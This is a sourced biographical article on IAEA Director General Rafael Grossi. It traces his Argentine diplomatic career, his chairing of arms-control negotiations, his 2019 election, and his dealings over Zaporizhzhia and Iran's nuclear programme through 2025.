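# Rafael Grossi: from Argentine diplomat to head of the IAEA and candidate for UN Secretary-General

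## From the Argentine foreign service to the IAEA's senior staff, 1985 to 2013

Rafael Mariano Grossi (born 29 January 1961) is an Argentine diplomat and the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. He took office on 3 December 2019 as the agency's sixth head and the first from Latin America. By January 2026 he was also Argentina's declared candidate to succeed António Guterres as Secretary-General of the United Nations. Before leading the IAEA, he worked on arms control for more than thirty years, both for Argentina and on the staff of international organisations.

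### The agency and the treaty behind it

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has two jobs that are slightly in tension. Its staff help countries use radiation in hospitals and on farms, and advise them on running reactors safely. Its inspectors check that those same countries are not secretly diverting uranium or plutonium to make bombs.

All member states meet once a year in the General Conference, which approves the budget. Between conferences, a Board of Governors of 35 states directs the agency. The outgoing Board picks 13 of the 35, chiefly the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the Conference elects the other 22. The Board approves inspection agreements, judges whether a state has broken one, and can take a breach to the UN Security Council. It also chooses the Director General by a two-thirds vote, for a four-year term, and the General Conference must approve the choice. The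 Director General runs the staff and tells the Board what the inspectors have found. He cannot punish anyone, so his influence depends on what he reports, how he words it and whether governments are willing to talk to him.

The agency calls its checks on nuclear material "safeguards". A state declares how much material it holds and where. Inspectors then visit, count and weigh items, and take samples. They also seal containers and install cameras in storage halls to detect any movement between visits. If the material doesn't match the records, the state has to explain why. The agency's threshold is a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make one bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). Inspectors who check declared material may never see what a state has hidden. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s alongside its inspected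 sites. After inspectors uncovered it in 1991, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in states that choose to sign it.

Most of these inspections are based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to others or help others build them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. In exchange, it has a right to civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

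Argentine governments, too, long refused to join the treaty, arguing that it permanently divided countries with nuclear weapons from those without. Argentina did not join until 1995, so Grossi spent his first ten years as a diplomat working for a country outside the treaty whose inspections he now directs.

### A secret plant and a new ministry unit

Grossi finished a political science degree at the Pontifical Catholic University of Argentina in 1983 and also attended the country's Diplomatic Academy. According to *Rafael Mariano Grossi*, Heftberger's profile for a Vienna diplomatic magazine, he had considered journalism and university teaching but wanted to be where people made decisions. He entered the foreign service in 1985 and first visited the IAEA that year with other young diplomats on disarmament fellowships. He remembers it as a technical place that never made the news.

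Argentina had its own nuclear problem by then. In November 1983, weeks before handing power to an elected president, its military rulers had announced that the country could enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily, from under one per cent in natural uranium to a few per cent for most power reactors or about 90 per cent for a bomb, and the same technology can do both. Engineers had built the plant in secret at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and the new civilian government had trouble finding out how far the programme went.

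The foreign ministry set up a unit for nuclear affairs, and Grossi asked to join it. In *Rafael Grossi* (2026), a January interview with the Buenos Aires Times, he recalled that nobody else wanted to, since young diplomats hoped for a desk that led to a posting in Washington or London. His chief told him that he would have to understand the technology. This was presumably Adolfo Saracho, the unit's first director, whom Grossi described to Heftberger as his mentor. Grossi spent almost a year training at nuclear facilities around Argentina and received a certificate from the national atomic energy commission.

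According to profiles in the Argentine press, he started in the field through joint work between the foreign ministry and INVAP, the state-owned company that builds Argentina's research reactors and had also built Pilcaniyeu. This may well be the same training described differently. His exact task there is not on record.

Like Argentina, Brazil was enriching uranium outside the NPT, and each country suspected the other. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil responded in 1987 and 1988 by showing each other their once-secret plants. Grossi told Heftberger that he accompanied the two presidents to one of them. In 1991 the two countries created ABACC, a joint agency for nuclear accounting. Its inspectors from each country check the other's facilities, and the IAEA works alongside them.

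Grossi told the Buenos Aires Times that a generation of young diplomats from both sides had decided an arms race was folly, and had changed the situation. That overstates the young diplomats' role. He was in his twenties for most of this period, and presidents opened the plants and signed the agreements. There is no reason to doubt his statement that he worked on ABACC, but it is hard to tell from his own account how much he contributed. He still cites it as an early example of what he calls active diplomacy.

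### Brussels, two books and the arms register

Grossi earned his master's degree and doctorate in Geneva. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Rafael M. Grossi* dates the doctorate, in international relations, to 1997. By August of that year he was working at the Argentine embassy in Brussels.

It is unclear whether Grossi ever held the rank of ambassador in Brussels. AS/COA's *Rafael Mariano Grossi*, a biography on the site of a New York organisation devoted to the Americas, lists him as "Head of Embassy" in Belgium and Luxembourg from 1998 to 2002 and Argentina's representative to NATO from 1998 to 2001. Some press profiles describe the first of these posts as ambassador to Belgium. Two official documents give him lower ranks. The United Nations' *Rapport sur la tenue du Registre des armes classiques* (1997) lists him as a counsellor, a middle-to-senior grade. Three years later, the United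 Nations (2000) listed him as "Minister", one step below ambassador, in a document that gives two other people the title of ambassador. He may have run the embassy as a deputy or while it had no ambassador.

In January 1998 the United States made Argentina a "major non-NATO ally", a status that eases access to American military equipment and training, and Argentina wanted someone in Brussels to keep up contact with the alliance. While Grossi had the job, NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in March 1999, and in the same month it began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's authorisation. He wrote about NATO's enlargement and the new map of international security in *Penúltima alianza* (1999), and about the limits of humanitarian intervention in *Kosovo, los límites del intervencionismo humanitario* (2000).

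Grossi's best-documented work from his Brussels years was in New York, where he chaired two groups of government experts on the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The General Assembly had created the register in December 1991, after the Gulf War showed the consequences of unchecked arms sales to Iraq. Each year governments report their imports and exports of tanks, armoured vehicles, heavy artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Nobody enforces the reporting, but the hope is that neighbours who can see each other's purchases will be slower to assume the worst. UN documents show that the two groups met separately, between March and August in 1997 and again in 2000, although some accounts describe one continuous presidency over those years.

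In *Developing the UN Register*, Chalmers and Greene (1997) found that the UN arms register was partly effective. All but two of the twenty largest arms exporters reported regularly, but the importer's and exporter's figures for the same deal matched in only 40 of 96 cases.

The 1997 group, with experts from 25 countries, was supposed to improve on this. At first a deal looked possible to lower the reporting thresholds from 100 millimetres in calibre to 75 for artillery, from 750 tonnes to 400 for warships, and from a range of 25 kilometres to 10 for missiles. Kervers (1998), the Dutch member of the group, pointed out in *Enhancing the Value of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* that the artillery change would have made the register more useful in Africa, where most guns fall between the two calibres. Kervers remembered no real objection to this change on its merits, but it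 failed because Egypt would accept no revision unless the register also covered weapons of mass destruction. Most of the others refused this, and South Africa and some others then made their consent depend on adding light weapons. Several governments also objected to a plan to have states report the weapons they already owned or built at home, because they thought such figures would endanger their security.

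That August, Grossi sent the Secretary-General a unanimous report with small changes. The reporting deadline moved from 30 April to 31 May, each government was to name a contact point, and the UN would publish any information states volunteered about their holdings and domestic production. Chalmers and Greene called the result a setback. Kervers thought critics undervalued a text that everyone had accepted, given that the 1994 review had ended without consensus on expansion.

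Kervers noted that Argentina was known to favour a wider register, yet Grossi, its expert, took no position in the group. That was sensible for a chairman who needed every member's signature, though it did not change Egypt's position. The 2000 group, also under Grossi, again reported unanimously and left the seven categories unchanged. The artillery threshold came down to 75 millimetres only after another review, in 2003.

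### Chief of cabinet in The Hague

In 2002 Grossi left Brussels to become chief of cabinet at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons. That April the member states, at American urging, had voted out the organisation's Brazilian head, José Bustani. They replaced him with Rogelio Pfirter, an Argentine career diplomat who promised to put it "firmly back on its feet", according to UN News' *Argentine named head of Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

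A chief of cabinet runs the private office of an organisation's head, decides which papers and visitors get through, prepares meetings with governments, and presses departments to carry out decisions. The job requires the head's trust, so it is unsurprising that Pfirter had a fellow Argentine in the post. The organisation's main work was supervising the destruction of declared stockpiles, which the Center for Strategic Decision Research put at over 71,000 metric tons of agents and nearly nine million munitions. The treaty allowed ten years for this, but Russia and the United States could not meet the deadline, and in 2006 the members extended it to 2012 for both. Grossi stayed until 2007, but a chief of cabinet's work rarely carries his own name, and little of what Grossi did there is on the public record.

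According to several profiles, in these same years he was chief of staff both at the OPCW and to Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, which would have meant running two private offices in two cities. AS/COA places him only at the OPCW from 2002 to 2007, under Pfirter, and his IAEA service begins in 2010.

The same confusion affects the claim that he visited North Korean nuclear sites and joined talks on freezing Iran's nuclear programme while working for the UN. The OPCW had no role at nuclear sites, and North Korea has never joined the chemical weapons treaty. The visits do not fit his later years at the IAEA either, because North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in April 2009 and did not let them back. He may have gone in some other capacity, but the date and purpose are unclear. The Iran meetings sound like the talks he attended for the IAEA in 2012, although those concerned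 suspected weapons research rather than a freeze.

From 2007 to 2009 Grossi was back in Buenos Aires as the foreign ministry's Director General for political affairs, a senior civil-service rank unrelated to the IAEA title. He coordinated the ministry's political departments. Some profiles say he was also Argentina's permanent representative to the UN in Geneva at some point. AS/COA lists no such post, and it is hard to fit into his career. He was still a counsellor in August 1997, so he is unlikely to have led a major mission before then, and his later posts leave no gap until some point in 2009. A more junior job in Geneva, perhaps around the time of his studies, seems more likely.

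### With Amano in Vienna

Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, took over the IAEA from ElBaradei in December 2009, and Grossi joined his staff the following month. Sources also disagree about his title there. INVAP and others have called him Deputy Director General. IFNEC's *Dr. Rafael M. Grossi* (2019), a biography from his time as ambassador, gives his title as Assistant Director General for Policy, and NRC's *Rafael Grossi*, on the American nuclear regulator's site, gives it as "Assistant Director General for Policy and Chief of Cabinet". "Assistant" is right. The difference matters because each of the IAEA's Deputy Directors General heads one of its large departments, such as the one that employs the inspectors, and Grossi headed none of them.

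As chief of cabinet, he did much the same work for Amano as he had for Pfirter. His policy role added advising on questions that involved several departments and dealing with the 35 governments on the Board. This included working out how to present inspectors' findings to them, when several would want the findings worded differently. In those years, much of that work concerned Iran.

In November 2011 Amano sent the Board a report with a long annex on what the agency called the possible military dimensions of Iran's nuclear programme. The annex set out evidence, some of it from member states' intelligence services, that Iran had worked on detonators, high-explosive tests and fitting a nuclear warhead to a missile, mostly in an organised programme that stopped in late 2003. Iran said the evidence was forged. In January 2012 Grossi flew to Tehran with a team led by Herman Nackaerts, the Belgian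 head of the safeguards department, to work out how Iran would answer the agency's questions. The team went back to Tehran in February. On both trips it asked to see Parchin, a nearby military complex where the agency suspected Iran had installed a steel chamber for explosive tests, and Iran refused.

Much of the argument was about procedure. Iran wanted a fixed list of questions, each closed for good once answered, and access to the documents behind the accusations. The agency wanted to be able to reopen a question if a later answer cast doubt on it, and it could not freely hand over papers that governments had supplied in confidence. Amano went to Tehran in May 2012 and came back saying that an agreement would soon be signed, but none was. Further rounds that year and in early 2013 also failed, while satellite pictures showed demolition and earth-moving at Parchin.

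It would be unfair to blame Grossi for this, since he neither led the team nor wrote its instructions. The agency closed the file only in December 2015, after Iran had reached a much larger bargain with the United States and five other powers. Grossi had left the agency's staff in June 2013, with the talks still deadlocked, to become Argentina's ambassador in Vienna.

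## Ambassador in Vienna and election to lead the IAEA, 2013 to 2019

Grossi became Argentina's ambassador to Austria on 10 June 2013 and also represented the country in Slovakia and Slovenia. More importantly, he was its permanent representative to the IAEA and the other international organisations in Vienna, including the UN's drugs and crime office and the body that prepares for a worldwide ban on nuclear tests. In that role he spoke and voted on his government's instructions. Argentina usually has a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors, so Grossi now sat among the governments whose disagreements he had been handling for Amano. As a national diplomat he could also chair negotiations between them, which he did from 2014.

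### A treaty amendment becomes a declaration

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since October 1996, commits its members to run their nuclear power plants safely, but it has no inspectors or penalties. Every three years the members, 77 by 2015, write reports on their own plants and question each other about them. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down, and the fallout kept residents out of nearby towns for years.

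Switzerland thought the convention should demand more after that. In December 2013 it proposed a new paragraph for Article 18, which covers design and construction. Builders would have to design new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate the surrounding land for a long time. The next sentence was the problem because it applied the same objectives to existing plants. Many reactors dated from the 1970s and 1980s, and rebuilding them to newer standards could be very expensive.

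The United States led the resistance, according to *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News. A senior American official argued that ratifying an amendment would distract members from participating fully in the existing convention. Other critics pointed out that American operators had already spent billions on safety since Fukushima. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, thought the motives were mainly political. In his view, some governments would have found it very hard to get an amended treaty ratified at home, and many feared the cost of refitting old plants.

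In spring 2014 two-thirds of the members voting agreed to hold a diplomatic conference on the Swiss text within a year, and Grossi chaired the working group that prepared it. IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) lists eight meetings between July 2014 and 5 February 2015. The participants thought the conference should decide by consensus, which in practice gave every opponent of the amendment a veto. When it became clear that the Swiss text could not pass by consensus, Grossi proposed a declaration instead. According to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*, an amendment would have bound only the countries that ratified it, and Grossi warned that a "two tiered" system would be a clear loss.

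The one-day conference on 9 February 2015 unanimously adopted his Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. The declaration keeps most of what Switzerland wanted for new plants. It calls on governments to assess the safety of existing plants regularly and make whatever improvements are "reasonably practicable or achievable", a phrase that gives each country much freedom to decide what it can afford. The declaration is not legally binding, but members undertook to describe in their national reports how they were applying its principles and to let the other members examine this at the next review.

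Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quoted Wanner as saying that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn't achieved", but in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, on the website of his own agency, ENSI, he called the result a success for the world and for Switzerland. He had grounds for both views, because the Swiss had lost the legal obligation but kept much of the wording. Grossi had got every signature by leaving out the part that some governments would not sign, as he had with the arms register in 1997. He told reporters it was "by and large" a good day for nuclear safety, which seems about right, given that an amendment without the United States would have left out the country with the most reactors.

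### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

From 2014 to 2016 Grossi also chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for selling nuclear material and equipment. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute, he was the first person to serve two successive terms as chair. The main exporting countries formed the group after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group's rules require buyers other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The group, which had 48 members by 2016, decides everything by consensus.

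India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT, so it could not meet that rule. In 2008, after a long argument, the group exempted India, allowing members to sell it reactors and fuel. India then wanted to join the group itself. As a member, it would have a say in the rules and could keep Pakistan out, since one objection is enough to stop a decision.

India did not apply to join the NSG until May 2016, according to *India and the NSG Membership*, published by the Delhi research institute IDSA. Pakistan applied as well. The group met in Seoul on 23 and 24 June and decided only to keep discussing how countries outside the NPT might take part. China was the most prominent opponent of admitting India by itself. It wanted criteria for every country outside the treaty, which would also have helped its ally Pakistan.

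Grossi's term as chair ended in Seoul, but his South Korean successor, Song Young-wan, asked him to consult all the members and outline a solution. On 6 December 2016 Grossi circulated a two-page draft of the commitments that an applicant outside the NPT would make. The Wire, an Indian news site, counted nine. They did not include signing the treaty, but they did include a promise not to conduct nuclear tests, which The Wire expected India to object to. India had observed a moratorium on testing since 1998 but had never accepted a binding ban. Another clause was meant to stop India from vetoing Pakistan by committing a new member not to block the next applicant from outside the treaty.

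The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control treaties, obtained the draft and attacked it in *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation*. It argued that looser entry rules would give countries less reason to stay in the NPT, because a country that had refused the treaty and built nuclear weapons would help write the export rules for countries that had accepted it. The association also thought the formula would let India join but keep Pakistan out, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in *Formula for new NSG members leaves Pakistan out*.

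No wording seems likely to have worked. Conditions strict enough for the treaty's defenders would probably have been too strict for India, and China would not have accepted terms that suited only India. The members never agreed on the draft, and India was still outside the group when Grossi left the embassy in 2019.

### A candidacy that lapsed

In September 2015 the government of Cristina Fernández de Kirchner announced that it would propose Grossi to head the IAEA for the term beginning in 2017, but he was not running in 2016. Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015, and on 20 May 2016 he presented his foreign minister, Susana Malcorra, as a candidate for UN Secretary-General.

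Macri's government may never have supported Grossi's candidacy, though the usual account is that it withdrew its support to help Malcorra. In *El liderazgo nuclear argentino necesita respaldo* (2016), an opinion article in La Nación, the president of the foundation NPSGlobal complained that the new government had not formally ratified the candidacy. She did not know why, but suggested the government might fear that two Argentines seeking international posts would spoil each other's chances. She found that argument weak, since Brazilians were then running both the UN's food agency and the World Trade Organization. She also recalled that in 2009 an earlier government had declined to put forward Rogelio Pfirter, Grossi's former chief in The Hague.

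Malcorra's bid cannot fully explain why Argentina did not nominate Grossi in 2016, because the Security Council settled on António Guterres in October and governments could nominate candidates for the IAEA until the end of the year. By December, Amano had broad support for a third term, which a Western diplomat described in The Wire (2016) as "a done deal". Another diplomat said that Argentina would wait until 2021 to put Grossi forward. Grossi later told the Buenos Aires Times only that the Macri government had meant to present him earlier and it had not worked out.

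### The San Juan and the NPT conference

On 15 November 2017 the Argentine navy lost contact with the submarine ARA San Juan in the South Atlantic, with 44 people on board. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna collects data from around 300 stations that monitor for nuclear explosions. Some use underwater microphones, because sound can cross whole oceans in sea water. According to Argentine press accounts, Grossi thought of asking the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, to have the recordings checked.

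Two stations, at Ascension Island in the Atlantic and the Crozet Islands in the Indian Ocean, had recorded a short, unusual signal from near the submarine's last known position a few hours after its last contact. Grossi passed the finding to Buenos Aires, and on 23 November a navy spokesman announced that the sound was consistent with an explosion. Mario Zampolli, a CTBTO engineer, was more careful, saying that it could be an explosion but that "there is no certainty about this" (Daily Sabah, *Nuclear test ban body heard noise near last known position of missing*, 2017).

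Searchers found the wreck a year later. La Nación's *Energía atómica. Un argentino dirigirá la agencia internacional más importante del mundo* puts it a little over 15 kilometres from the position calculated from the signal, though other accounts put the distance closer to 20. Grossi's part in passing on the news is well documented, but the claim that the idea was his rests on press profiles.

Earlier that year Macri had announced that he would nominate Grossi for a different post, the presidency of the 2020 NPT Review Conference. The treaty's members approved the appointment on 10 May 2019, according to the Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Argentine Ambassador Rafael Grossi appointed chair of review conference* (2019). The president has to get the members, who include nearly all the world's governments, to accept one document on how well the treaty is working and what they should do next. He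 can draft compromises and choose whom to press, but any member can block the result. The 2015 conference had failed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Disarmament was going badly, and diplomats expected the 2020 conference, due fifty years after the treaty entered into force, to go worse.

A president usually spends the year before the conference sounding out governments, but little is on record about whom Grossi consulted or what they told him. In autumn 2019 he spoke about the upcoming conference at the Amaldi Conference, a meeting on arms control, and asked the audience for ideas and comments. By then he was also a candidate to lead the IAEA, a job he could hardly combine with the conference presidency.

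Argentina prepared for that. Diplomats told Webb and Kimball (2019), in *Argentine Selected to Lead IAEA*, that the government planned to propose Gustavo Zlauvinen, its deputy foreign minister, who had represented the IAEA at the UN in New York from 2001 to 2009. Zlauvinen became president. Grossi had left the role before the conference met, though some biographies still say he presided over it. The pandemic delayed the meeting from April 2020 to August 2022, and it ended after four weeks without an agreed document. Russia rejected the final draft because of its passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops had occupied that March.

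### The 2019 election

Amano died on 18 July 2019, midway through his third term. Choosing a Director General normally takes about a year, but the Board decided to do it by October, and the United States had wanted it done by September. The main reason for the hurry was Iran, where the agency's inspectors were monitoring and reporting on the nuclear program. President Donald Trump had taken the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018, and since July 2019 Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits one by one.

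Argentina presented Grossi's candidacy on 2 August, and this time the government campaigned for him. According to El Cronista's *La otra campaña*, Macri received him at the presidential palace, a section of the foreign ministry assigned all its staff to the campaign, and Grossi planned a tour that included Washington, Paris, London, Moscow, Berlin and China. He also planned to court European Union governments to weaken his Romanian rival's support among Romania's neighbours.

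That rival was Cornel Feruta, who had been Amano's chief coordinator and was now acting head of the agency. Zerbo, whom Grossi had approached about the San Juan, was Burkina Faso's candidate. The fourth candidate was Marta Ziakova, the head of Slovakia's nuclear regulator.

Feruta offered continuity with Amano, who had said as little as possible in public. Grossi held press conferences and wanted the agency to explain itself more. "Uncertainty arises from silence," he said in an interview quoted in the Buenos Aires Times' *Grossi one of four candidates for top job at UN nuclear watchdog* (2019). In the Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Letter from the Argentine candidate to the IAEA DG* (2019), he promised "firm and fair" inspections, more effective technical aid for developing countries, and closer cooperation between the agency's departments. He also promised to work towards equal numbers of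 women and men on the staff; women then held about 30 per cent of the professional and senior posts. Webb and Kimball noted that he was the only one of the four candidates to stress reform of the bureaucracy. He and Feruta differed little on substance, and diplomats interviewed for Murphy's *Argentina's Grossi takes lead in race to head U.N. atomic watchdog* (2019) expected no major change in how the agency dealt with Iran.

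Argentina also argued that it was Latin America's turn. At the September General Conference, its government called Latin America and the Caribbean the only region that had never led the agency. But the five previous heads had come from the United States, Sweden (twice), Egypt and Japan, so Eastern Europe had never led it either, and Feruta could have made the same argument.

To win, a candidate needed the votes of two-thirds of the Board members who voted. That meant 24 votes if all 35 members voted, or 23 if one abstained. Twelve opponents could therefore block any candidate. The Board held two non-binding straw polls before moving to formal secret ballots. The table gives the tallies as the IAEA (2019) announced them.

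| Date in October 2019 | Vote | Grossi | Feruta | Zerbo | Ziakova |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | First straw poll | 15 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 | Second straw poll | 15 | 14 | 5 | withdrawn |
| 21 | First formal ballot | 15 | 14 | 5 | – |
| 21 | Run-off | 16 | 17 | – | – |
| 28 | Run-off | 20 | 14 | – | – |
| 29 | Run-off | 24 | 10 | – | – |

Zerbo's elimination on 21 October at first helped Feruta, who gained three votes to Grossi's one and took a narrow lead. Two countries abstained, according to Energynomics, a Romanian trade publication. Both camps then had a week to lobby. On 27 October Macri, who had sponsored Grossi's candidacy, lost the Argentine presidential election. This might have hurt Grossi, but he had been telling people that nuclear policy was one of the few things Argentina's parties agreed on. When the Board voted on 28 October, Grossi gained four votes and Feruta lost three.

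If one more ballot didn't settle the election, the Board would vote on Wednesday on whether to accept the leading candidate. On Tuesday 29 October, Feruta lost four more votes, Grossi gained four, and one country abstained. That gave Grossi 24 votes, one more than he needed, and the IAEA (2019) announced the total that day.

The ballots were secret, so nobody outside the delegations can say for certain which countries changed their votes. Diplomats told Murphy that Brazil and the United States backed Grossi. Washington never announced its support, though Energy Secretary Rick Perry had said in September that Grossi "sounds like a perfect candidate", according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina's Grossi tops straw poll in race to head UN's nuclear watchdog* (2019). Before the vote, his interviewer at the Buenos Aires Times listed many more supporters: all the Latin Americans, Canada, several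 European countries, a couple from the Middle East, two from Africa, India and Pakistan, with France likely and Russia and China undecided. This was a campaign count, though some of it may well have been right.

It is harder to establish why countries backed Grossi than which ones did. Grossi thought it helped that Argentina exports nuclear technology without dominating the market, which made it acceptable to both industrialised and developing countries. The previous contest for the post, he noted, had split the two groups. Iran is the obvious explanation for American support, and *U.N. Atomic Agency Picks New Leader Who Seeks to Strictly Monitor Iran* (Norman, 2019) linked that support to Grossi's pledge of strict monitoring. But Feruta had praised the same inspections, and there is no evidence that Grossi promised Washington anything he had not said openly. After the vote he told reporters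 that he was "absolutely independent and impermeable to pressure", according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog picks Argentina's Grossi as next chief*.

The Board appointed him by acclamation on 30 October, and the General Conference approved the choice at a special session on 2 December. He started work the next day.

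## Director General of the IAEA since 2019

Grossi took over an agency whose inspectors need a government's consent for almost everything they do. A government that has signed a safeguards agreement still issues the inspectors' visas and can reject individual inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 with several of the most experienced. The Director General can request a special inspection of a place the state has not declared. If the state refuses, he can only go to the Board, and a veto can block any further step in the Security Council. He has even less power over safety, since no treaty entitles him to station anyone at a power plant.

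Grossi does not need permission to travel, call presidents, draft compromises, or decide what to tell the public and when. He constantly uses this freedom, which Amano used sparingly.

### Across the front line to Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine on 4 March 2022. It has six reactors and is the largest in Europe. Ukrainian staff kept operating it under Russian guard.

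The main danger at the plant was a loss of cooling, not a repeat of Chernobyl. Grossi explained the difference to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, in an interview that Nuclear Engineering International summarised. The Chernobyl reactor had no protective dome and contained graphite, which burns. Fuel gives off heat long after a reactor shuts down, so pumps have to keep water moving over it. If the plant lost its outside power and the diesel generators then failed, the fuel could melt, as it did at Fukushima.

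Grossi spent months trying to get into the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Ukraine's state nuclear company objected in June that a visit would make the occupation look legitimate, and Russia and Ukraine disagreed about whose territory he should travel through. In August shells hit the site repeatedly, with each side blaming the other, and Russia finally accepted a route through Ukrainian-held territory. Grossi left Vienna on 29 August with about a dozen experts and crossed the front line on 1 September, despite shelling that morning. He toured the plant for a few hours. Some of the team stayed for several days, and two remained after that. Colleagues have relieved them in rotation ever since.

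Leaving staff at the plant probably mattered more than the visit. Until then, outsiders had depended on two warring governments for news of the plant. The agency's own staff could now report when a power line failed or a drone exploded nearby, although the Russian management has often delayed or refused them entry to parts of the site. They rarely say who carried out an attack, which has irritated Kyiv. Grossi's team usually could not prove who was responsible, and they might have lost their access if they had accused Russia without proof.

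He also wanted an agreement. In a report of 6 September 2022 he proposed a protection zone around the plant, and he took the idea to Volodymyr Zelensky in Kyiv and Vladimir Putin in St Petersburg. Ukraine wanted Russian soldiers and weapons out of the plant. Putin had by then signed a decree declaring it Russian federal property. By spring 2023 Grossi had given up on the zone, and on 30 May he read five principles to the Security Council instead:

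- Nobody should attack the plant or launch attacks from it.
- Nobody should use it to house heavy weapons or troops that could take part in an attack.
- Nobody should put its outside power supply at risk.
- All sides should protect the systems essential to its safe operation.
- Nobody should do anything to undermine these principles.

Neither country signed the principles. As with the Vienna Declaration in 2015, Grossi had left out the main dispute, in this case who should control the plant, to find wording that nobody openly rejected. The principles did not stop attacks on the site, which drones hit in April 2024, but they gave him something to cite after each one.

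He has had more success with narrow, practical requests. The IAEA (2025) reported that by September 2025 it had sent 217 missions to Ukraine, involving 176 staff, and had people at every nuclear power station and at Chernobyl. Zaporizhzhia then had only one outside power line, which it lost later that month, and diesel generators ran the cooling for about four weeks. Grossi persuaded both armies to cease fire locally so that crews could repair two lines. In the UN's *IAEA / GROSSI BOARD OF GOVERNORS*, footage from that November, he called these temporary ceasefires an important point. He has also urged Russia not to restart the reactors while the fighting continues.

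### A second term without a contest

After the drawn-out vote of 2019, Grossi ran unopposed in 2023. The Board reappointed him in March, and the General Conference approved the appointment by acclamation in September, for a term from 3 December 2023 to December 2027. Neither Russia nor the Western powers put up a rival, even though they agreed on very little by then. His refusal to assign blame at Zaporizhzhia may have helped with Moscow, but incumbents at the agency usually get a second term anyway.

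### Iran: sealed recordings and lost knowledge

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had given inspectors more access than its basic safeguards agreement required, including camera surveillance of the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. In December 2020, after the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament ordered the government to end this additional access in February 2021 unless the United States lifted its sanctions.

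Grossi flew to Tehran that February and came back with a temporary agreement for up to three months. Ordinary inspections would continue and the cameras would keep recording, but Iran would hold the recordings. It would hand them over if the United States returned to the deal and otherwise erase them. This was meant to let the agency later reconstruct what it had been unable to monitor.

The two sides extended this arrangement by a month, then argued about who could change the cameras' memory cards. In September 2021 Iran agreed to prolong some of the monitoring, and the Western powers dropped a planned Board resolution against it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. Iran then kept inspectors out of a centrifuge workshop at Karaj until December. It took down 27 cameras in June 2022, when the Board censured it over another matter.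 The United States never returned to the deal, and the agency never got the recordings. Grossi had given the negotiators more than a year, which was valuable, but the agency has no reliable count of the centrifuges Iran built in that time.

Inspectors had earlier found traces of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. The agency had concluded that these places were part of a structured programme in the early 2000s. In June 2025 Grossi told the Board that Iran had either not answered the agency's questions or given answers that were not technically credible. He also said Iran had tried to "sanitise the locations", as quoted in Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025). He was also alarmed by the more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Iran had accumulated since the early 2000s.

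On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, the first such finding against Iran since 2005. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

The strikes wrecked much of Iran's equipment and left the agency not knowing where the country's uranium was. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the agency's "significant quantities". Most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade is already done. Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month.

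Grossi called the inspectors' return his "number one priority", according to UN News' *Iran* (2025). Iran's parliament voted the same day to suspend cooperation. He still reached an agreement with the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, in Cairo on 9 September. It set out how inspections would resume, but left access to the bombed sites for further talks. Iran warned that the agreement would end if UN sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany had already started the process of restoring them under a clause of the 2015 deal, and the sanctions came back at the end of the month.

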